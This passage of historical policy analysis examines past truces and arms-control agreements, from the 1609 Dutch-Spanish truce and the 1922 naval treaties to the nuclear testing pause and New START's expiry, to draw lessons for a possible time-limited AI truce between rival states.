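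Prince Maurice, who led the Dutch war party, made a settlement even less likely. He and his circle misrepresented the Spanish side's message as a demand that the Dutch accept the king as their sovereign, when the Spanish conditions took Dutch independence for granted.

When the truce ran out, Spain first restricted Dutch trade, ordering Dutch ships out of every port of the empire in Europe and North Africa and banning Dutch goods. The army waited for months because it had no cash. In 1622, death and desertion cut its force besieging Bergen-op-Zoom from 18,000 men to 7,000. From 1625 the army stayed almost entirely on the defensive while Spain relied on embargoes and attacks on Dutch shipping. Spanish officials had never planned a conquest. The marquis of Aytona, one of the king's senior ministers, argued in 1622 that the Dutch would be weaker enemies without their trade with Spain and Italy,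 and that Spain could then expect a good settlement.

That is a preventive motive, pursued mostly by economic means. Older accounts instead describe the war as a stubborn attempt to win back lost subjects, and Peter Brightwell thinks the crown cared most about keeping its empire's territory intact. José Alcalá-Zamora calls the war a fight for economic survival. Israel, who has used more of the Dutch and Flemish records, also treats trade and the colonies as central. If Israel and Alcalá-Zamora are right, a declining state let a truce lapse because its rival had grown too much during it.

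The 1609 truce probably prevented about twelve years of fighting, though without it the war would perhaps have had lulls while Spain found money. It also left Spain facing a richer enemy. The pattern was *calm followed by relapse*, except that the later land war was more limited. By 1629 Spain had committed large forces to Italy and had no money for a field army in the Low Countries. *The Holland Towns and the Dutch-Spanish Conflict, 1621-1648* (1979) describes an armistice under discussion around then, which would have lasted four to six years on the sole condition that it cover the Indies as well as Europe. Eight years of war had not won Spain the terms it had demanded in 1621, and in 1648 it formally recognised Dutch independence.

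### The naval treaties and the Pacific War

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had plans for much larger battle fleets. In 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year ban on building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between the American, British and Japanese fleets, according to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online. The three powers, with France and Italy, signed a treaty on roughly these lines in February 1922. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a promise that the Americans and British would not strengthen most of their island bases in the western Pacific.

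Japan perhaps had the most to gain, even though its share was the smallest. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. The United States could outbuild Japan whenever it chose, so a ceiling on both restrained the Americans more. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan could get the security at sea it wanted without paying for a new generation of capital ships.

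Other Japanese officers thought the ratio dangerous. Their leader, Katō Kanji, wanted 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender to win. At 70 per cent the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, too weak to win by that standard, and at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong, enough to win.

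Roger Dingman's 2010 history of the treaties for the U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, reports that navies scrapped ships as agreed and governments cut naval budgets. Competition moved to cruisers, which the 1922 treaty did not cap in number. American admirals, who could no longer count on fortified bases, put their effort into aircraft carriers and submarines that could cross the Pacific without them. The limits on ships therefore encouraged better designs, which the treaty hardly restricted. A cap on compute could push AI developers towards better algorithms in the same way.

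A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and the building holiday to 1936. It allowed Japan a little over 60 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers, but the Americans agreed to build theirs slowly, so Japan would have 72 per cent in 1935 and a falling share after that. The treaty also called for another conference in 1935, the year when Japan would be strongest relative to the United States in these ships, which both navies thought essential for a battle in the Pacific.

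Even this compromise caused a furious fight in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi argued that refusing it would set off an arms race that Japan couldn't win. After the attack on Hamaguchi, Katō Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito rejected any further use of ratios but denied that Japan meant to enlarge its navy. Two months earlier the navy had asked its designers to start designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built.

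Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed the American government's regret and accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. Grew (1934), the ambassador in Tokyo, was more worried. He wrote in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Japan had planned its navy on the assumption that the United States would never build all the ships the treaty allowed. He urged Washington to build them, and to keep the same ratio with Japan after the treaty ended, whatever the cost. The Spectator's *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) expected the Americans to build up to the treaty limit before it expired.

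Grew also guessed, wrongly, that Japan would back down before an arms race began. Nearly half its budget already went to the army and navy, and its debt was approaching a year's national income. But Japan left the last naval conference in January 1936, and Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that by 1940 its fleet was stronger than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined.

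Japan attacked the United States almost five years after the treaties expired. By then, a new American programme had changed the outlook. In July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, Congress voted to enlarge the navy by 70 per cent. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) gives the Japanese projections of how this would change the balance. The last column is based on those projections.

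| | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | American fleet relative to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 1942 | 65% | 1.5 times |
| 1943 | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 1944 | 30% | 3.3 times |

By the planners' rule of thumb, Japan's chance of winning a great naval battle would shrink in 1942 and be gone in 1943. (The figures include American ships in the Atlantic. In the Pacific alone, Japan had ten aircraft carriers and the United States had three in December 1941.) According to Record, Japan's leaders reasoned that since war was coming anyway and Japan was getting relatively weaker, it was better to fight now. They did so even though they doubted that they could win a long war.

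Japan's leaders faced a loss of oil as well as a worsening naval balance. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's stocks would last 18 to 24 months in normal use, and Washington demanded withdrawal from China and Indochina before it would resume trade. Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic ruin dictated the decision for war. In Morton's account, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano, at first responded to the embargo by urging the government to leave its alliance with Germany and reach an agreement with the United States. By September he was arguing that Japan should fight rather than submit. The expected decline at sea therefore helps explain why Japan struck in 1941 and not later, but the embargo and the American demands explain much better why its leaders saw no acceptable peace.

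The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought the United States should never have signed the treaties, because they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless. After the war, many Japanese concluded that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war by keeping them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, present-day historians generally agree that the treaties improved relations and saved money for a time, but depended on favourable conditions that disappeared in the 1930s.

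Nobody has shown that Japan would have attacked in the 1920s without a treaty, so it is hard to credit the agreement with postponing a particular war. It did spare Japan an arms race that it would have lost, and the prospect of losing such a race was part of its motive in 1941. The United States weakened this benefit by staying well below the treaty limit for years and then building very fast. Japan could close the gap during those years, but then saw that its advantage would soon disappear. Had the United States built steadily up to the limit, as Grew advised, Japan might never have come near 70 per cent of American naval strength, and it would have had less of a temporary advantage to exploit.

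### Munich as bought time

In September 1938 Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had said it was Germany's last territorial demand in Europe. The agreement was formally a permanent settlement, not a truce, and it didn't limit anyone's weapons. But in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British appeasement was mainly a way to delay a war that British leaders expected to have to fight. These leaders believed that the balance had already shifted towards Germany by 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade.

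On this reading, Britain expected to gain from waiting, and Germany had the motive to attack early. In November 1937 Hitler told his senior commanders that Germany had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, because its relative strength would decline afterwards. In August 1939 he told his generals that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. But Hitler also wanted conquest for its own sake, and a leader who wants a war will find reasons to start it soon. His remarks fit the theory of preventive war, but they do not show that fear of decline caused the invasion of Poland.

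Historians also disagree about what British prime minister Neville Chamberlain was trying to do. Christopher Layne thinks Chamberlain hoped to deter Germany altogether. Bombers would threaten German cities and fighters would prevent a quick defeat, so Germany would face a long war in which the British Empire had the advantage. Others believe he expected the Munich settlement to last. He told a crowd in London that it meant "peace for our time", and a month later he complained to his cabinet that people were putting too much emphasis on rearmament. A government simply buying time should have wanted to arm as fast as it could. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, continue the debate with Ripsman and Levy over how British leaders made these decisions.

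Whatever the motive, both sides used the delay. At the time of Munich the Royal Air Force had only a handful of modern fighter squadrons, and its radar chain was incomplete. By the summer of 1940 most of its fighter squadrons flew Hurricanes or Spitfires, and radar covered the southern and eastern coasts. Those defences probably saved Britain from invasion.

Germany gained more on land. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications at Munich, and without them it had no real chance of holding out. In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what was left of the country and took over its arms factories and the equipment of an army that could have fielded more than thirty divisions. When Germany invaded France in May 1940, three of its ten armoured divisions relied on Czech-built tanks. Germany's diplomatic position also improved. The Soviet Union, which had a treaty to help defend Czechoslovakia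 if France did so first, made a pact with Germany in August 1939.

The delay gained at Munich helped Britain's defense but hurt that of Germany's neighbors. Ripsman and Levy's account of what British leaders intended could be right even if the policy was a mistake, because leaders who plan to use a delay well may still misjudge how much their rival will gain from it. An AI truce that set no limits on military forces would carry the same risk, because each government would know its own plans for the delay much better than its rival's.

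War would very probably have come sooner without the Munich Agreement. Hitler had ordered his forces to be ready to attack Czechoslovakia by 1 October 1938, and Britain had already mobilised its fleet. It is less clear whether Britain and France would have fought, or whether Germany could then have won, and some German generals feared defeat. The agreement delayed a general war by eleven months, but Hitler, whose demands it was supposed to satisfy, decided when that war began.

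### Britain's acceptance of American power

Britain handled the rise of the United States without any truce. By 1900 the American economy was well over 50 percent larger than Britain's, and the United States was building a modern navy. The transition is one of the few on Allison's list that ended without war, although the two countries came close to a serious crisis. In December 1895 President Cleveland threatened to impose a border between Venezuela and British Guiana if Britain refused arbitration, and Britain accepted.

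Britain then made more concessions. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal share in the control of any canal across Central America, which allowed the United States to build and run the Panama Canal alone. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border voted with the Americans, which infuriated the Canadians. Over the next few years Britain reduced its squadrons in the western Atlantic and withdrew its last garrisons from Canada. By then it had stopped planning seriously for a war with the United States.

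None of these concessions had an expiry date, so neither government had to consider what would happen when they ended. The concessions also settled the disputes that could have started a war. Britain did not ask the United States to slow its growth or hand back its gains, whereas Spain asked the Dutch for both in 1621. A state can give up something its rival wants on its own, but limiting a rival's growth requires the rival's consent and then its continued good faith.

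Historians disagree about why Britain gave way. Some point to a common language, similar political institutions and a growing feeling of kinship on both sides. Others think Britain had little choice, since it couldn't defend Canada, was fighting a hard war in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 and faced a new German fleet much closer to home. The two explanations are compatible, and together they make the case a poor model for rivals who share neither institutions nor a common enemy.

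The commitment problem is another reason for caution, since Britain had no guarantee that American demands would stop there. The Americans did ask for more, and in 1922 Britain accepted formal equality in capital ships. In 1927, talks on cruisers in Geneva broke down in public anger. But American demands mostly concerned the western hemisphere and naval prestige, and none threatened Britain's survival. A declining state can keep conceding as long as its rival's demands don't threaten its survival. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI could not count on that.

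## The Cold War: attacks considered, a testing pause and détente

Unlike Britain in 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945 each faced a rival that would soon be able to destroy it. Officials in both capitals discussed striking a rival's nuclear programme before it matured, but neither government attacked. From 1958 to 1961, the two countries stopped testing nuclear weapons. That pause is the closest Cold War parallel to an AI truce because it temporarily limited one technology without restricting the rest of the rivalry.

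### The end of the American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Washington had known for years that its monopoly would end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any country outside its alliances before they became a threat. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread, but American leaders were often cryptic about it because the country prided itself on never striking first. Gentile's definition of preventive war includes striking an enemy that seems to be threatening an air attack, which can be pre-emption, so fewer people may have favoured preventive war in the strict sense.

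Some advocates of preventive war spoke openly after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered.

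The military case for preventive war was weak. In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe. NSC-68, a policy paper that Paul Nitze and others wrote for President Truman in April 1950, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by 1954. It still recommended rearmament rather than preventive war, because a first strike probably wouldn't make Moscow surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the expected build-up gave Washington a reason to avoid a showdown in 1950 and 1951, while US forces were weak, and that Washington became readier to risk one around 1953.

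President Eisenhower privately took the idea of preventive war seriously. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race had to go on indefinitely, its cost might drive the country to war or dictatorship, and the government would then have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment. Powell makes the same point, that a state may fight because endless deterrence costs too much. In 1954 a military study group raised the option of provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, and late that year he approved a policy that rejected preventive war. The United States let its monopoly go mainly because it expected a war to be ruinous and hard to win.

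### China's bomb

China's nuclear programme was an easier target, since China couldn't hit back at the United States. Burr and Montford (2003) show in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that senior officials in the Kennedy administration considered military action against it. Kennedy and his advisers thought a nuclear-armed China would threaten American security and win influence in Asia. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage to a nuclear strike on a chosen target.

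Kennedy preferred to pressure China through a test ban treaty with Moscow, which would isolate China if it went ahead with its nuclear program. If China ignored the pressure, the United States and the Soviet Union might agree on military action. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action. Khrushchev didn't respond to the hints and argued that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb. An agreement between the two leading states could therefore have made an attack on a third state more likely. A truce between the United States and China might similarly raise the risk of an attack on a country that was catching up in AI.

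Lyndon Johnson's advisers returned to the question in September 1964 and decided against an unprovoked American strike. State Department specialists had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance little and that an attack might only delay the programme. Johnson's advisers also approached the Soviet ambassador, who seemed to regard a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on 16 October. American intelligence had predicted in August that the test would not come before the end of the year, and analysts were surprised that the bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium. A strike based on what Washington knew could have missed the most important facilities.

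### Soviet hints in 1969

Five years later, Soviet officials were the ones asking about an attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river in March 1969 and clashed again in Central Asia in August. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Soviet officials asked other communist parties similar questions, and in September a journalist with ties to the KGB, the Soviet security service, wrote in a London newspaper that an attack was possible.

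The main account of who wanted an attack comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. Shevchenko wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat with very large nuclear weapons, and that Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior general, objected that a few bombs wouldn't defeat such a large country and many could start a world war. This is one man's second-hand account, so the details are uncertain. China also had nuclear bombs by then, and probably a few missiles that could reach Soviet cities. An American under secretary of state said publicly on 5 September that a major war between the Soviet Union and China would deeply concern Washington.

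The Soviet Union may have meant the hints mostly to frighten China into talks, and if so they worked. The Soviet prime minister met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border negotiations opened in October. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that month.

In both cases the government considering an attack wanted the other superpower's consent and failed to get it. A government thinking of attacking the United States or China over AI would have no stronger power to ask for consent.

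### How the testing pause worked

Fear of radioactive fallout pushed governments towards a pause in testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva. According to Burr and Montford, they concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

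All three countries hurried to finish tests before the pause began. The United States alone carried out 37 in Nevada in seven weeks, many of them very small. An AI truce with a starting date known in advance could set off a similar rush to complete training runs.

The testing pause rested on parallel public statements rather than a signed agreement, with no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test. When the American commitment expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any tests beforehand. Khrushchev pledged in January 1960 that the Soviet Union wouldn't test unless the Western powers did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on the history of nuclear weapons. From then on the pause had no expiry date, and either side could end it at any time.

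During the pause, Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out about 35 experiments with yields of less than a pound of TNT, which officials decided were not nuclear tests. France, which had not promised to stop testing, set off its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Moscow later complained that a member of the Western alliance was testing while the Soviet Union held back.

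The treaty talks went badly because of inspections. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell earthquakes from explosions, and Eisenhower also hoped they would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. This is the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe, in which thorough monitoring exposes the state that admits it. American experts also came to believe, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought, and critics devised elaborate theories of how the Soviets could cheat. Even so, by spring 1960 the negotiators had agreed on a treaty banning all but small underground tests. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its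 territory on 1 May, and the Paris summit that might have settled both points collapsed.

Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) describes the moratorium as fragile from the start, because weapons establishments were pressing to resume testing. Another warning came in October 1960, when Khrushchev told Menzies, the Australian prime minister, that the suspension of tests was becoming less important, as Menzies recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister* (1961). Menzies also listed concessions that the West made in March 1961, including a cut in yearly inspections from a fixed twenty in each country to as few as twelve.

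### The Soviet breakout

Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that testing would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet Union announced the decision on 31 August and exploded a 16-kiloton bomb the next day. It carried out nearly 60 more tests by early November, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October. That bomb was more than three times as powerful as the largest American test and over 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

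The first American test, a small underground one, came on 15 September. According to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the decade's news, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had resumed testing "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". Testing in Nevada could start quickly, but fallout limited it to low yields. Large American tests in the atmosphere didn't begin until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet test.

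Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962, and 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in the six years before the pause. At that earlier average, a 34-month pause would have held back about 110 tests. In the 16 months after the pause, the two sides carried out about 150 more tests than the earlier average would have produced. Testing was already accelerating in 1958, so some of the surge would have come anyway, but the pause still delayed tests more than it prevented them.

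The tests improved Soviet weapons. Kennedy admitted in March 1962 that they had brought substantial gains, and said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. But the tests did little to change the military balance. American intelligence concluded in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 missiles that could reach the United States, which had several dozen of its own, as well as missile submarines and a far larger bomber force. A new bomb design affects the balance only after it has been built and deployed, so the United States had years to respond even though it had missed the preparations for the tests. Rivals could have much less time to respond to an AI system that its developer could copy and use as soon as training finished.

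It is harder to say whether the breakout brought war nearer, because it came during the Berlin crisis. The Berlin Wall had gone up on 13 August, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city in late October. Burr and Montford judge that the tests added to the tension, but the crisis also helped cause the tests, since Khrushchev wanted to look strong. In early September Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, outlined a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces, but as an option if fighting broke out over Berlin. No one in Washington seems to have proposed attacking because of the tests, and the United States responded by testing more.

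### The treaty that replaced the pause

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both governments wanted an agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections. Washington reduced its demand from twenty inspections a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. The Joint Chiefs opposed a full test ban, arguing that only continued testing could keep the United States ahead. McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought the risk was greater without a treaty.

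In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side can detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needs no inspectors. It has no end date and is still in force, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

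It did little to slow the arms race. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, credits it with responding to fears about fallout but gives it little credit for restraining arsenals, and Burr and Montford say that it made underground testing routine. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can detect might last just as well but also do little to restrain the rivals.

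Some underground tests leaked radioactive debris that could drift across borders, which the treaty also forbade. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes an informal understanding that both governments would keep quiet about each other's technical violations. They could overlook the leaks because these gave neither side a military advantage. A suspicious AI training run would be harder to overlook because it might give one side an advantage.

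### The launcher freeze and the window of vulnerability

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea for five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, restricted defences against missiles so that neither side could hope to block the other's retaliation.

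The freeze applied to launchers because satellites could count missile silos and submarines but couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads that could hit different targets, beginning with the United States in 1970. Between 1972 and 1980 the American total of long-range warheads rose from roughly 5,700 to 9,200 and the Soviet total from roughly 2,500 to 6,000. This worried Americans because the freeze kept the United States at 1,054 silos for its land-based missiles while Soviet warheads increased, and planners assumed that an attacker would need to aim about two warheads at a hardened silo to destroy it.

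| Warheads on each attacking missile | Missiles needed to aim two warheads at every American silo |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,108 |
| 3 | 703 |
| 10 | 211 |

With one warhead per missile, the attack would have needed more land-based missiles than the roughly 1,600 the Soviet Union had, but with ten per missile, 211 of its 308 heaviest missiles would have been enough. American critics of the agreements expected such an attack to become possible in the early 1980s and called that period a "window of vulnerability". The leading critic was Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements and resigned from the American delegation in 1974. He argued that after such a strike the president might have to give way, because retaliating against Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones. The biography *America's Cold Warrior* describes him as a leading authority on strategy who had been with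 the president during the Berlin and Cuban crises, so officials could not easily dismiss his argument.

About half of the American warheads were on submarines, and most of those would have survived a Soviet attack on silos. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that vulnerable silos didn't make the whole American nuclear force vulnerable. Two years later the CIA decided that it had overestimated the accuracy of an important Soviet missile.

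For the question of truces, Washington's reaction matters more than whether its fear was justified. Many influential Americans expected the United States to lose much of its relative power within a few years, and the agreement they blamed for this was still shaping both arsenals. Their remedy was to build new missiles and submarines. The historical record contains no serious proposal to attack the Soviet Union before the window opened.

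The Interim Agreement, a time-limited freeze between hostile great powers, also expired without an attack or a sudden rush to build launchers. In late September 1977, shortly before it expired, both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated, and in 1979 they signed a successor, SALT II. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both sides largely observed it until 1986.

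### What kept the peace

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that arms control agreements repeatedly slowed and sometimes halted the rival's nuclear development, and that strong verification let each side trust the other to comply. It also credits the 1972 agreements, along with New START (2010), with cutting deployed warheads. That is wrong about the 1972 agreements, which, as Woolf points out, did not limit the number of deployed warheads. Woolf also thinks they dampened the arms race, but notes that real cuts came only with the treaties of the 1980s and those after the Cold War, when relations had improved.

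The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that the Nixon administration wanted to use the talks to stop a Soviet build-up in numbers that Congress wouldn't pay to match, while staying free to compete in accuracy, submarines and multiple warheads, where the United States led. Brendan Green makes a related argument in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). On this reading, the agreements shifted the arms race from numbers to quality and were not what prevented war.

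Secure retaliation is the obvious candidate to explain why the superpowers avoided war. Once each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, either would have lost more in a war than it could win, as in the rows of Fearon's example where the declining side prefers peace. The timing fits, since the peace held in the decade before 1972, when no treaty limited the superpowers' missiles, and after 1977, when no ratified treaty limited launchers. But Green argues that American leaders doubted the balance would stay secure and kept looking for ways to escape it. Njolstad's *In Search of Superiority* (1994) likewise calls American policy a continuous search for superiority.

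The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president who faced the actual prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. This could explain why leaders bought weapons in the hope of an advantage but refused to rely on that advantage in a crisis. The explanation is plausible, but the essay *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons, which is a reason not to treat any one cause as settled.

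The two explanations also overlap. The ABM Treaty helped keep retaliation secure because neither side had to build ever more missiles to get through the other's defences. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, Russia developed new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, that President Putin has said are meant to counter American missile defences (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). The withdrawal led to a slow arms build-up but not to war.

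In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a new détente based on AI arms control and draws parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s. Those years produced a testing pause that collapsed and a treaty that covered only what outsiders could detect. The larger agreements came after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States, when neither expected to win the race outright. Rivals could survive the failure or expiry of these agreements because each could still retaliate, and they would lose that protection if AI could make retaliation insecure.

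### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Moscow Times (2026) describes it as a temporary measure like its predecessors, with a ten-year term and one possible five-year extension, which President Biden used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired.

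New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply to Putin's offer to extend its limits for a year. President Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a "new, improved and modernized" treaty. Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) reports that American critics thought the limits stopped the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together. China isn't bound by these limits, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China's position outside the agreement made restraint harder to justify for the countries inside it, as France's tests had in 1960.

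ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thinks the legal limits had held back a Russian build-up. She also warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead in putting extra warheads on its missiles if the United States began to expand, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. This is the overhang problem again, because both countries could exceed the old limits with warheads they already have in storage.

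In the ten months since, neither government has announced that it has exceeded the limits. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would observe them for as long as the United States did. The head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, told reporters that the expiry hadn't changed the threats facing the country and that a decision on warhead numbers was still open, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. In March the Air Force tested a missile with two re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026) reports that the service had scheduled the test years earlier, but a suspicious observer couldn't be sure of that.

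American plans might reduce the pressure to expand nuclear arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that would put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has historically driven arms racing. The review would also give the president more options for using smaller nuclear weapons in regional wars, which could make nuclear use more likely in a crisis.

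New START's expiry therefore supports the lesson of 1977, though ten months is a short test. The treaty's end gave neither side a reason to strike early, since extra warheads wouldn't have let either one escape retaliation. But it does show how hard a lapsed agreement is to replace. The Kremlin said in September that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). By 20 October, Moscow saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

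On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi didn't repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The three leaders set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

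## Time-limited deals over nuclear programmes

The Cold War treaties bound two states that could destroy each other, but North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 were far weaker than the United States. The United States offered them fuel, reactors or sanctions relief if they limited their nuclear programmes, and kept the option of bombing those programmes if they didn't. The deals held back a technology that everyone expected to shift power, and governments that stood to lose power had plans to attack.

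### North Korea's freeze

In the spring of 1994 North Korea ejected the inspectors from its reactor at Yongbyon and prepared to extract enough plutonium from the used fuel for about six bombs within months. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, and Ashton Carter, an assistant secretary, spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for war, according to their account in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*. They had plans to strike the site and to mobilise hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow. Perry said in 2017, in remarks that iNFOnews published, that the United States had often promised to prevent a North Korean bomb, "but then we really meant it".

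The Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war with North Korea, according to Newser's *Pentagon in 1994*. South Korea's defence minister told Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to documents the National Security Archive (2014) released. In June 1994 the former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, agreed to freeze its nuclear programme.

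Under the *Agreed Framework*, signed in October 1994, the United States promised North Korea 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern reactors less useful for making bombs. North Korea's freeze covered a small working reactor, an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the consortium that was to build the replacements. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that North Korea would let inspectors account for all its nuclear material only later, and would dismantle its reactors after that. So for years inspectors could monitor little beyond the frozen buildings.

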